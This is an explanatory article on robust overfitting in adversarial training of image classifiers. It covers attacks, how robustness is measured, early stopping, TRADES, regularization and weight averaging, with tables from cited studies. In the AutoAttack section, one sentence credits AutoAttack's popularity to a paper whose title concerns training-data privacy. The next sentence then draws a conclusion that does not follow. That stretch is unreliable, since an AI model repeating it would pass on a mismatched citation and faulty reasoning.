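# Why mitigation methods for robust overfitting recover only a few points of robust test error

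## Adversarial training and the late rise in robust test error

Adversarial training is the standard way to make an image classifier withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to its inputs. Past a certain point, more training keeps lowering the classifier's error on attacked versions of its training images but raises its error on attacked images it has never seen. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named this problem robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* and found it on all four datasets they tried. Researchers have since proposed many remedies, but most recover only a few percentage points more than the crudest one, which is to keep a copy of the model from before the error rises.

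### Adversarial examples and training against them

A classifier takes in the colour values of an image and puts out one score per class, called a logit. Its answer is the class with the highest logit. Suppose a classifier $g$ correctly assigns an image $x$ to class $c$. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, call another valid image $z$ an adversarial example for $x$ if

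$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c \quad \text{and} \quad d(x,z) \le \epsilon.$$

The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation radius, and $d$ measures how far apart the two images are. Most work uses one of two distances. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, $d$ is the largest change to any single colour value, so an attack with $\epsilon = 8/255$ can change every value by up to 8 levels on the usual 0–255 scale. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, $d$ is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a big change to one pixel leaves less room to change the others.

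Adversarial training builds such changes into the training objective, which has two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\delta_i \in \Delta} \ell(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i), y_i).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $x_i$ is a training image with label $y_i$, and $\Delta$ is the set of changes no larger than $\epsilon$. The loss $\ell$ is normally the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any permitted change can cause on an image. The outer minimum means that training searches for weights that keep this worst-case loss low.

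Solving the inner problem exactly is out of reach for large networks, so practitioners approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts from a random change within the radius and then repeats two operations:

$$\tilde\delta = \delta^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta^{(t)}), y), \qquad \delta^{(t+1)} = \max(\min(\tilde\delta, \epsilon), -\epsilon).$$

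Each step of the attack moves every colour value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss, then cuts back any total change larger than the radius $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 8/255$ and $\alpha = 2/255$, a colour value that started at 100 and now stands at 107 rises to 109 if the gradient is positive, and is cut back to 108. If the gradient is negative, it falls to 105. Ten such steps (PGD-10) can move a value by 20 levels, which is enough to cross its permitted range of 16, so the random start does not limit which values the attack can reach.

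Each attack step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, and the weight update requires one more of each, so adversarial training with PGD-10 takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

### Measuring robustness, and why PGD alone is not enough

Robust error is the percentage of images that a model gets wrong under a stated attack. Many papers instead report robust accuracy, which is 100 minus robust error. Training runs in epochs, each a pass over all the training images, and researchers save checkpoints (copies of the weights) along the way. The best checkpoint is the one with the lowest robust test error, and the final checkpoint is the model at the end of training. The late rise is the robust test error at the final checkpoint minus that at the best checkpoint. It differs from the robust generalization gap, which is robust test error minus robust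 training error at the same checkpoint. A model can have a wide generalization gap at its best checkpoint, before the late rise begins.

All of these numbers depend on the attack. When PGD fails to find an adversarial example, one may still exist, so robust error under PGD is only a lower bound on the true figure. Croce and Hein traced PGD's misses to two features of the method. It uses a fixed step size, and its success varies a good deal with the size chosen. It also usually climbs the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient with respect to the image is

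$$(p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \nabla_x z_i,$$

where the $z$ are logits, the $p$ are the probabilities computed from them, and $y$ is the correct class. When $p_y$ is close to 1, every term is close to zero. With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the factor $1 - p_y$ is about 0.12. Multiply both logits by ten and the model makes exactly the same decisions, but the factor drops to about two billionths. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient still works. Once computer arithmetic rounds the gradient to zero, though, the attack has no direction to move in. This is one form of gradient masking: the model looks robust to PGD and is no harder to fool than before.

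Testing with a single attack can make a model look much more robust than it is. Croce and Hein tested a model from Atzmon and colleagues that classifies CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Its error was 18.7% on clean images and 20.3% under an improved PGD attack on the cross-entropy with radius 0.031. A wider set of attacks raised the error to 59.8%. Dividing the logits by a constant before running ordinary PGD was enough to reveal much of the difference.

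The wider set, AutoAttack, runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that start with a step of twice the radius and halve it when progress stalls. One maximizes cross-entropy, and the other maximizes a ratio of logit differences that does not change when all logits are scaled by the same factor. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs no gradients. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* credits AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, its automatic convergence checks and the diversity of its attacks.

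 AutoAttack has lasted well, since that paper dates from July 2026.

When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models, robust error was higher than originally reported for all but one, and more than 10 points higher for 13. It rose from 42% to 46.6% for a CIFAR-10 model from Rice, Wong and Kolter, and from 68.6% to 100% for one defence. So robust error measured with PGD tends to be a few points too low for plain adversarial training, and may be very unreliable for a new defence.

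### The discovery on CIFAR-10

Rice and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet-28-10, a 28-layer network with ten times the standard width, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. They used PGD-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 for both training and testing. The learning rate, which scales each weight update, started at 0.1, and they cut it tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then rose to an average of 51.4% over the last five epochs. Robust training error kept falling during this late rise of 8.2 points.

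In ordinary deep learning, long training rarely raises test error in this way. Networks often reach zero training error and still do well on new images. Even in this run, error on clean test images fell slightly between the best and the final checkpoint, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so anyone tracking only clean error would have missed the rise in robust error.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examined the test images behind this rise in ResNet-18 networks. It collected the images that the best checkpoint classified correctly under PGD-20 and the last checkpoint did not. Without an attack, the last checkpoint still classified more than 95% of them correctly, but its accuracy on them fell steeply as the attack radius grew towards 8/255. By the last checkpoint, a smaller perturbation was enough to change the model's prediction on these images.

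A bigger network lowers robust test error but does not prevent its late rise. When Rice and colleagues doubled the width factor from 10 to 20, the error fell to 41.8% at the best checkpoint and 48.8% at the end of training, which is still a rise of 7.0 points.

### The rise on other datasets

The same paper repeats the experiment on SVHN (photographs of house-number digits), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in a hundred classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). The attack was PGD with ten steps, except on ImageNet, where it took five steps for $\ell_\infty$ and seven for $\ell_2$.

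| Dataset | Norm and radius | Network | Best checkpoint (%) | End of training (%) | Late rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | PreAct ResNet-18 | 39.0 | 45.6 ± 0.40 | 6.6 |
| SVHN | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | PreAct ResNet-18 | 25.2 | 26.4 ± 0.27 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 43.2 | 51.4 ± 0.41 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | PreAct ResNet-18 | 28.4 | 31.1 ± 0.46 | 2.7 |
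| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | PreAct ResNet-18 | 71.9 | 78.6 ± 0.39 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | PreAct ResNet-18 | 56.8 | 62.5 ± 0.09 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | ResNet-50 | 62.7 | 85.5 ± 8.87 | 22.8 |
| ImageNet | $\ell_2$, 3 | ResNet-50 | 63.0 | 94.8 ± 1.16 | 31.8 |

The ± figures are standard deviations over the last five epochs of a run, so they don't measure how much the error would vary if the training were repeated. Rice and colleagues kept the same headline figures and standard deviations in the conference version of July 2020. Both versions give the $\ell_2$ radius on ImageNet as 76/255 in one place and 128/255 in another. The preprint's appendix gives 3, which is the only value that fits its attack steps of 0.5.

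The ImageNet rises are by far the largest and the hardest to interpret. Rice and colleagues continued training released models instead of starting from scratch, and the $\ell_\infty$ model's robust error first fell from 66.4% to 62.7% before rising. It then swung by around nine points between epochs, and measuring from the lowest point of such a noisy curve exaggerates the rise. Error on clean images also rose, from 37.0% to 50.5% for $\ell_\infty$ and from 40.1% to 63.2% for $\ell_2$, whereas on CIFAR-10 only error on attacked images rose. The ImageNet models were getting worse at the task as a whole, so some of their rise may reflect unstable training that the CIFAR-10 run did not have.

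Croce and Hein list a reported robust error of 71.9% for the CIFAR-100 model they obtained, but AutoAttack measured 81.1%. This difference is larger than the late rise in robust error. Their PGD variant on the cross-entropy already gave 79.4%, close to the 78.6% in the table for the end of training, so they may have tested a late checkpoint and compared it with the best checkpoint's score.

### Changing the learning rate

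On CIFAR-10, robust test error starts to rise right after the first learning-rate cut. To test whether the cut was responsible, Rice and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 under four smoother schedules. One lowered the rate by 0.01 every 50 epochs over 500 epochs. Another lowered it gradually from 0.1 to 0.01 between epochs 100 and 150. A third followed a cosine curve from 0.1 to zero, and the fourth was a cyclic schedule in which the rate rose to 0.2 and then fell.

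Robust overfitting appeared under all four gradual schedules, though the error curves were smoother. The best checkpoint under each was also worse than under the abrupt schedule, which reached 46.7% robust test error against PGD-10. So the sudden cut in learning rate produces the sharp drop in error that precedes the rise, and spreading the cut out loses part of that drop without preventing the rise.

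The cyclic schedule was a partial exception, since its best checkpoint came near the end of training. Extending it to 300 epochs made both the best and the final checkpoint worse. In a separate run with a one-step attack, which takes less compute, a 50-epoch cyclic schedule ended at 53.2% robust test error, about level with the 53.7% best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run. The model still underperforms if trained for too few epochs and overfits again if trained for too many.

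Tuning the abrupt schedule helped only a little. Cutting the learning rate to 0.006 instead of 0.01 lowered the best checkpoint's robust test error from 46.7% to 46.0%, while a milder cut to 0.05 gave 49.3%. The error still rose late in training in the tuned runs. On SVHN, where training started at the lower rate of 0.01, the rise began before any cut. This fits the paper's suggestion that overfitting sets in once the rate is below some threshold, whether it was cut to that level or started there.

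### The size of the attack matters

Adversarial training with a radius of zero is ordinary training, so the late rise in robust test error should fade as the radius shrinks. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, trained models on CIFAR-10 with $\ell_\infty$ radii of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255. The rise in their curves is markedly weaker at 2/255 than at the larger radii.

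The trend reverses above a radius of 8/255. Between the best and last checkpoints, robust test error rose from 52.2% to 57.5% at 8/255, from 61.3% to 65.9% at 12/255, and from 68.7% to 71.9% at 16/255. The late rise thus shrinks from 5.3 to 4.6 to 3.2 points, even though the error itself is much higher at larger radii. Wei and colleagues do not name the attack they used, so these figures are safer to compare with one another than with other papers' results. They attribute the pattern to features shared by several classes, saying that a model trained at a large radius learns fewer of these features to begin with.

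The $\ell_2$ rises on SVHN and CIFAR-10 may also be so small because the $\ell_2$ attack is effectively smaller. An $\ell_2$ radius of 128/255 allows a change of length up to 0.5, while an $\ell_\infty$ attack of 8/255 that moves all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR image to their limit makes a change of length 1.7. CIFAR-100 fits this explanation less well, with rises of 5.7 and 6.7 points, so the radius cannot fully explain the results.

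### Catastrophic overfitting is a different failure

Training against a one-step attack, usually the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), requires much less computation than training against PGD-10, because FGSM takes one large step in place of many small ones. FGSM training sometimes fails abruptly, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, reproduced this failure with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. Robust error on held-out images under PGD-10 jumped from 55% to 99.5% in one epoch, while the model remained robust to the one-step attack used in training.

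Pan then saved the weights every 100 batches to see what happened within that epoch. Between two neighbouring checkpoints, error on clean images fell from 27% to 20%, while robust error under PGD-10 rose from 56% to 89%. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack also fell from 0.82 to zero, meaning that the one-step attack no longer pointed towards a harmful change. The result was gradient masking, with robust error dropping to 14% under a weak three-step PGD attack even though PGD-10 broke the model.

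Catastrophic overfitting and robust overfitting call for different tests. Rice and colleagues point out that a stronger attack on the training images exposes catastrophic overfitting, because the model has adapted to a weak attack and is vulnerable on training and test images alike. Robust overfitting shows up only on test images, under the same attack used in training, while robust error on the training images keeps falling.

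The radius also seems to affect catastrophic overfitting and robust overfitting differently. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025), one-step fine-tuning on the Caltech256 image dataset began to overfit catastrophically at a radius of 12 and got worse from 16 upwards, the range in which Wei, Guo and Wang found that robust overfitting eased. The fine-tuning experiments used different data and a pretrained model, so the contrast is only suggestive.

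Better evidence comes from a run in which robust overfitting occurred without catastrophic overfitting. Rice and colleagues found that FGSM training on CIFAR-10 with a step size of 10/255 eventually led to catastrophic overfitting. Reducing the step size to 7/255 prevented this, but robust test error under PGD still rose from 53.7% at the best checkpoint to 59.8% at the end of training.

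## Early stopping and how recovery is counted

Early stopping means keeping the best checkpoint and discarding the training after it, as could have been done with that last FGSM run. It requires no change to the network, the loss or the data, so a more complex method is only worth using if it does better. Papers often leave it unclear whether their method does, because "recovering robust error" can refer to three different quantities.

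### Three ways to count

Suppose plain adversarial training has a robust test error of $B$ at its best checkpoint and $F$ at its final one, and a remedy finishes its own training at $R$. The late rise is $F - B$. The gain beyond early stopping is $B - R$, which is positive only if the remedy's final model beats the best checkpoint of the plain run. Together they make up the difference between the two final models:

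$$F - R = (F - B) + (B - R).$$

Suppose adversarial training without a remedy ends at 55% robust test error, its best checkpoint has 47%, and training with the remedy ends at 46%. A paper that compares final checkpoints would report a 9-point gain, but saving the best checkpoint would have recovered 8 of those points without the remedy.

The third quantity, the robust generalization gap, behaves differently because it also depends on the training images. Rice, Wong and Kolter published their training logs in the code repository *robust overfitting*. One log covers 110 epochs of training a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with PGD-10 as the attack and a tenfold cut in the learning rate at epoch 60.

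| Epoch | Robust training error (%) | Robust test error (%) | Gap (points) | Clean test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59, just before the cut | 54.0 | 52.8 | −1.2 | 26.6 |
| 64, best checkpoint | 43.7 | 47.4 | 3.7 | 18.9 |
| 109, final checkpoint | 36.1 | 51.9 | 15.8 | 16.7 |

The gap between robust training error and robust test error widened by 12.1 points from the best checkpoint to the final one. The late rise in robust test error accounts for only 4.5 of those points. The other 7.6 came from falling error on attacked training images, which does no harm in itself.

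The gap between robust training error and robust test error can also shrink because training error stays high. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) compares plain adversarial training with early stopping and three newer training methods on the same type of network. Early stopping had the smallest gap but not the lowest robust test error. It ended training near epoch 100, when the model still misclassified about 40% of the attacked training images, which kept the gap small.

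### The late rise depends on how one measures it

The late rise varies a good deal with the length of training and the attack, even for the same network and dataset. The four results below come from PreAct ResNet-18 networks trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. The first comes from the log above, the middle two from *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021), and the last is the baseline from *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*.

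| Training length | Test attack | Best checkpoint (%) | Final checkpoint (%) | Late rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 epochs | PGD-10 | 47.4 | 51.9 | 4.5 |
| 160 epochs | PGD-1000 | 49.4 | 57.0 | 7.6 |
| 160 epochs | AutoAttack | 52.7 | 58.6 | 5.9 |
| 200 epochs | PGD-20 | 47.2 | 55.6 | 8.4 |

The middle rows are the most informative because the training was the same and only the attack changed. Switching from PGD-1000 to AutoAttack raised the best checkpoint's error by 3.3 points and the final checkpoint's by 1.6. The best checkpoint's advantage is therefore 1.7 points smaller under the stronger attack, and a remedy that removes the whole late rise in robust test error will look more impressive in a paper that tests only with PGD.

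The size of the late rise also depends on how "final" error is defined. In the 110-epoch log, robust test error varies by more than two points within the last five epochs. Averaging over those epochs, as Rice and colleagues do in their tables, gives a final error of 50.8% and a late rise of 3.5 points instead of 4.5. That one-point difference is as large as many of the gains that papers on remedies report.

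### Stopping on held-out images

Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest test error makes the reported error slightly too low, because the test images were used to make the choice. Rice and colleagues therefore set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, measured robust error on them during training, and kept the checkpoint with the lowest error. The ResNet-18 chosen this way had a robust test error of 46.9% under PGD-10, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint chosen on the test set.

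Stopping on held-out images thus recovered all but 0.2 points of a late rise of several points in robust test error. It only picks among the models that plain training produced, so its gain beyond early stopping, measured from the best checkpoint, can't be above zero. Here it is −0.2 points.

The 1,000 held-out images are enough because early stopping only has to avoid the much worse models that come later, not find the single best epoch. An error near 47% measured on that many images has a standard error of about 1.6 points, eight times the difference between 46.9% and 46.7%. But in the 110-epoch log, robust test error stays between 47.4% and 47.9% from epoch 63 to epoch 67, so choosing any of these five checkpoints adds at most half a point of error.

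The best epoch to stop at is also fairly predictable under a stepwise learning-rate schedule. In the 200-epoch baseline above, the best checkpoint came at epoch 103, three epochs after the first cut in the learning rate. According to the notes in the *robust overfitting* repository, one epoch of training after the cut is often enough. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) likewise reports that robust test accuracy starts to fall rapidly at the cut at epoch 100. Stopping soon after the cut saves nearly half the computation of the full 200 epochs.

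Some papers select checkpoints more generously than this. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* reports its wide-network results at the best checkpoint for each defence, chosen separately for each attack. The PGD-20 and AutoAttack errors in one row may therefore come from two different models, and a user could deploy only one of them.

### Classical remedies trained to the end

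Early stopping is an old remedy for overfitting. Rice and colleagues tried four others on a PreAct ResNet-18. Two add a penalty $\lambda\,\Omega(\theta)$ to the training loss, where $\Omega$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights ($\ell_1$) or of their squares ($\ell_2$, or weight decay) and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The other two alter the training images. Cutout blanks out a square patch of each image, and mixup blends two images and, in the same proportion, their labels.

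The table gives robust test error under PGD-10 at radius 8/255. The second-to-last column shows the gain beyond early stopping, measured from the plain run's best checkpoint, which has an error of 46.7%.

| Remedy | Remedy's best checkpoint (%) | End of training (%) | Gain beyond early stopping (points) | Clean test error at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping on held-out images | 46.7 | 46.9 | −0.2 | 18.2 |
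| Cutout | 46.7 | 48.8 ± 0.79 | −2.1 | 16.8 |
| Mixup | 46.3 | 49.1 ± 1.32 | −2.4 | 23.3 |
| $\ell_1$ penalty | 48.6 | 53.0 ± 0.39 | −6.3 | 15.9 |
| $\ell_2$ penalty | 46.4 | 55.2 ± 0.40 | −8.5 | 15.7 |

In the early stopping row, "end of training" means the checkpoint selected using held-out images. The other four remedies all finish worse than early stopping, even though Rice and colleagues used the best strength they could find for each.

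The same results look much better when recovery is measured from the end of a plain training run. The 200-epoch baseline finished with 55.6% robust test error under PGD-20, a slightly stronger attack. Relative to that figure, cutout recovers about 6.8 points and mixup about 6.5. A paper that reported only these differences could present either method as a cure for robust overfitting.

Comparing only best checkpoints also makes methods look better than they are. Mixup's best checkpoint is 0.4 points better than the best checkpoint from plain training, but its final model is 2.4 points worse than that same checkpoint, so the small improvement requires early stopping. Of the additions that Rice and colleagues combined with early stopping, only extra pseudo-labelled images helped substantially.

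The robust test error for the $\ell_2$ penalty is uncertain. The main table gives 55.2% in both the preprint and the conference version by Rice and colleagues, but a fuller table in the preprint's appendix gives 51.4%. The appendix also reports a late rise of 8.8 points, which fits only the higher figure. If 55.2% is right, the penalty recovered almost nothing compared with the end of a plain run. If 51.4% is right, it recovered about half of that run's late rise. Early stopping gives lower robust error in either case.

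#### Too little or too much regularization

Even a well-chosen penalty can't match early stopping, because robust test error is robust training error plus the robust generalization gap, and a stronger penalty shrinks the gap but raises the training error. Rice and colleagues tried four strengths of the $\ell_1$ penalty, each ten times the last. With the two weakest, the model fitted the attacked training images and robust test error rose late in training. With the two strongest, the training and test curves nearly coincided and the late rise disappeared, but only because the model did badly on both sets of images. The $\ell_2$ penalty followed the same pattern over a wider range of strengths.

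The best compromise between these extremes was still worse than the best checkpoint. One plausible reason is that a penalty acts throughout training, so one strong enough to prevent the harmful fitting after the learning-rate cut also limits the useful learning before it. Early stopping does not affect that earlier learning.

Cutout and mixup fail in slightly different ways. Rice and colleagues varied the cutout patch from 2 to 20 pixels across. Larger patches reduced the late rise in robust test error but never removed it, and cutout with early stopping only matched early stopping alone. With mixup, robust test error kept falling gradually during training, so mixup partly countered the overfitting. But it also made the error noisy and left the model with 23.3% error on clean images, about five points more than the early-stopped model.

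*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* repeats the comparison, using PGD-20 as the test attack and strengths taken from Rice and colleagues. None of the four beat early stopping in this comparison either, so a fault in one team's code is unlikely to explain the result.

### TRADES and the unstopped baseline

Rice and colleagues drew a more uncomfortable conclusion about newer training methods, and TRADES was their main example. Zhang and colleagues introduced it in 2019, and it was widely seen as a substantial improvement on PGD training. For each image $x$ with label $y$, it minimizes

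$$\mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy on the clean image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far an attack can move the model's predicted probabilities, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this second term.

Zhang and colleagues proposed TRADES as a replacement for plain PGD training and reported a robust test error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack. Their paper describes 100 epochs of training with a learning-rate cut at epoch 75, but the released code stops at epoch 76, so the result included early stopping. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES for 200 epochs, its error was 44.1% at the best checkpoint and 50.6% at the end. Plain PGD training on the same Wide ResNet, tested with the same attack, had an error of 42.3% at its best checkpoint, slightly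 lower than either early-stopped TRADES result.

The identity shows how an unfair baseline can reverse this result. In the original CIFAR-10 run, which used a somewhat stronger attack, the error of PGD training rose from 43.2% to 51.4%. Stopped TRADES had 45.0% error under that attack, so it appears 6.4 points better than unstopped PGD training. This apparent advantage is the late rise of 8.2 points minus the 1.8 points by which stopped TRADES is worse than stopped PGD training.

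Differences in when training stopped were easy to overlook. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, tabulated the settings behind 21 papers on adversarial training for CIFAR-10. Only TRADES and the paper by Rice and colleagues used early stopping. Training length ranged from 30 to 300 epochs, and several of the shorter schedules ended soon after a learning-rate cut, which has much the same effect as early stopping. Gains claimed over a baseline trained for 200 epochs may therefore come partly or wholly from the late rise in the baseline's robust test error.

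The papers also differed in other training settings. TRADES used a weight decay of $2\times10^{-4}$, while Rice and colleagues used $5\times10^{-4}$, and the two handled batch normalization (a rescaling of the values inside the network) differently when they generated attacks. Pang and colleagues found that switching between the two sets of settings could change robust accuracy by about 5 points, and that the choice of weight decay alone could lower it by more than 7. When they retrained TRADES with better settings, it again ranked first on the AutoAttack benchmark. The comparison by Rice and colleagues therefore shows that plain PGD training can reach the reported TRADES result, but not which loss is better under equal conditions.

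Later experiments come closer to equal conditions:

| Network and attack | Checkpoint | PGD training (%) | TRADES (%) | TRADES advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-34-10, PGD-20 | Best | 43.9 | 43.7 | 0.2 |
| Wide ResNet-34-10, AutoAttack | Best | 47.4 | 46.9 | 0.5 |
| PreAct ResNet-18, AutoAttack | Best | 52.7 | 51.5 | 1.2 |
| PreAct ResNet-18, AutoAttack | Final | 58.6 | 54.5 | 4.1 |

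The Wide ResNet rows come from *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, and the ResNet-18 rows from Dong and colleagues. At the best checkpoint, TRADES has a small advantage over PGD training, which on the Wide ResNet is about as large as the variation between repeated runs. On the ResNet-18, the advantage grows to 4.1 points by the end of training, because robust test error rises after the best checkpoint by 3.0 points with TRADES and 5.9 with PGD training. TRADES therefore weakens robust overfitting, but saving the best checkpoint of a plain PGD run gives most of the same benefit.

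Early stopping of the attack is a separate technique that sometimes has a similar name. Some methods end the PGD attack on a training image after fewer steps, which makes training easier. Pang and colleagues tested one such method on a ResNet-18 and found that it lowered error on clean images by three to four points. It raised robust test error by less than one point under PGD-10 but by about two points or more under AutoAttack, so testing with PGD alone would have missed most of the increase.

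### What early stopping costs

The checkpoint with the lowest robust error often isn't the one with the lowest clean error. In the 110-epoch log, robust test error was lowest at epoch 64, when clean test error was 18.9%. By the end of training, clean error had fallen to 16.7%. Stopping at epoch 64 therefore lowers robust error by 4.5 points compared with training to the end, but raises clean error by 2.2 points.

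The exchange rate depends heavily on the network. Dong and colleagues measured both errors on CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack for robust error:

| Network | Robust points gained by stopping | Clean points lost by stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-34-10 | 6.3 | 0.2 |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | 5.9 | 2.2 |
| VGG-19 | 3.1 | 6.5 |

Early stopping barely lowers clean accuracy for the Wide ResNet. For VGG-19, an older design, it lowers clean accuracy by about twice as much as it improves robustness, and a user who expects few attacks might reasonably prefer the final model. A remedy could therefore be useful even if it only matched the best checkpoint's robust error, as long as it kept the final model's lower clean error. Chen, Zhang and colleagues claim this kind of better trade-off for their remedy in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*.

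Early stopping also leaves a lot of training unused. At the best checkpoint in the log, the model still fails on 43.7% of attacked training images. Further training on these images might teach it something useful, if a remedy could separate that from what does harm. This possibility is the main reason to look for something better than early stopping.

### Wider networks and much longer training

Stopping early also means assuming that robust test error won't fall again if training continues. In ordinary deep learning, test error sometimes falls, rises and then falls again as a model becomes more complex, a pattern known as double descent. Enlarging the network and training it for longer both increase complexity, and two experiments on adversarial training differ in which of these they varied.

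Rice and colleagues trained networks with width factors from 1 to 20 for 200 epochs. Robust test error at the end of training followed a double-descent curve as width increased, with the second fall starting at a width factor of about 5. At every width, however, robust test error rose late in training. They concluded that double descent and robust overfitting are separate, since larger networks helped and longer training hurt.

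Dong and colleagues kept the network size fixed and trained for far longer. They trained a Wide ResNet-28-5 with a constant learning rate of 0.1 and no weight decay, and measured robust error on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10. Robust test error fell, rose as usual, and then fell again after about 1,000 epochs. For a medium-sized network, the error fell and then rose without falling again, and for a small one it fell throughout. They argue that robust overfitting is the early part of a double descent over training time, and attribute it to label noise that the attacks introduce.

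The two results are compatible, because a 200-epoch experiment ends well before the fall that begins around epoch 1,000. But that fall undercuts the claim that longer training always makes robust error worse. The late rise that researchers measure therefore depends partly on when they stop training.

So far, the second fall in robust test error matters little for choosing a model in practice. Dong and colleagues report that the error comes down again, but they do not claim that it drops below the early minimum. They saw the second fall with cyclic and cosine learning rate schedules over 1,000 epochs, but not with a stepwise schedule that cut the rate at epochs 100 and 500. They suggest that the very low rate late in training may delay the second fall rather than prevent it. Because PGD-10 makes each epoch take about eleven times as much compute, 1,000 epochs of adversarial training take as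 much as 11,000 ordinary ones, while early stopping yields a model after little more than 100 adversarial epochs.

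## Smoothing the weights

Early stopping keeps one set of weights from the tens of thousands that a training run passes through. Weight smoothing tries to do better, either by averaging many of those sets or by training the network to tolerate small changes to its weights. Averaging alone leaves most of the late rise in robust test error in place by the end of a long run. Adversarial weight perturbation, the best-known method of the second kind, removes nearly all of that rise on CIFAR-10, but it improves on early stopping by only about two points.

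### Averaging the weights

Training proceeds as usual on the weights $\theta$. After every step, the program also updates a second copy $\theta'$, which it uses only for testing:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta.$$

The decay rate $\tau$ is slightly below 1 and sets how quickly old weights fade from the average. Weights from $k$ steps ago have a share of $(1-\tau)\tau^k$. With $\tau = 0.999$, the newest weights make up 0.1% of the average, those from 1,000 steps ago 0.037%, and all those older than 3,000 steps together 5%. As a rule of thumb, the average covers the last $1/(1-\tau)$ steps, which is 1,000 steps for $\tau = 0.999$ and 200 for $\tau = 0.995$. With 128 images per step, an epoch on CIFAR-10 has 391 steps, so these windows are about 2.5 and 0.5 epochs long.

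This version is an exponential moving average. Stochastic weight averaging originally gave equal weight to the checkpoints from the end of each epoch and put the average into the network once, after training. *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2021) instead averages every step within a window of several epochs and restarts from the average after each epoch, so the attack always targets a network close to the one users will get.

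Averaged weights need fresh batch normalization statistics, because the stored ones were computed with different weights. Hwang and colleagues found that clean images work about as well as attacked ones for recomputing these statistics, which avoids a computationally heavy round of attacks. When Pan skipped the recomputation in the experiments on catastrophic overfitting, the benefit of averaging disappeared.

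The usual argument for averaging weights is that it imitates an ensemble, a group of models that pool their predictions. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) pooled two separately trained Wide ResNet-28-10 networks and lowered robust test error on CIFAR-10 from 45.6% to 44.3%, under AutoAttack plus one further attack. They also compared three snapshots from a single run in which robust error stayed level. On the 10,000 test images, each snapshot made about 888 mistakes that the other two did not, so pooling them could help. Adversarially trained networks tend to be locally linear, and for a linear model, averaging the weights gives the same result as averaging the predictions.

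### Why the average overfits later

Rebuffi and colleagues trained the same type of network for 400 epochs with the TRADES loss and cut the learning rate tenfold two-thirds of the way through. Without averaging, robust test error under a 40-step PGD attack began to rise shortly after the cut. The averaged model had lower error, which also rose, but more slowly.

The decay rate explains the delay. With batches of 512 images, an epoch had roughly 98 steps, so $\tau = 0.999$ gave an averaging window of about ten epochs. Just after the cut, the average still consists mostly of weights from before the overfitting. Thirty epochs later, those weights make up only about 5% of it, and by the end of training, another hundred epochs on, the average consists almost entirely of overfitted weights.

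A longer window doesn't solve this. In a test of several decay rates, the best for ordinary training images was 0.9925, a window of about 130 steps. At higher rates, the average included too many deteriorated models. With stronger data augmentation that kept robust error flat after the cut, a longer window was always better.

Averaging also helped when there was no overfitting to suppress. When Rebuffi and colleagues added 500,000 pseudo-labelled images, the unaveraged model's robust test error no longer rose late in training, but averaging still lowered it. They concluded that averaging works best when successive models stay equally good. One of their results fits this conclusion poorly. Turning off even the standard random cropping should make overfitting worse, yet averaging helped more without it, lowering robust error from 57.7% to 50.3%, compared with 46.3% to 45.6% with cropping.

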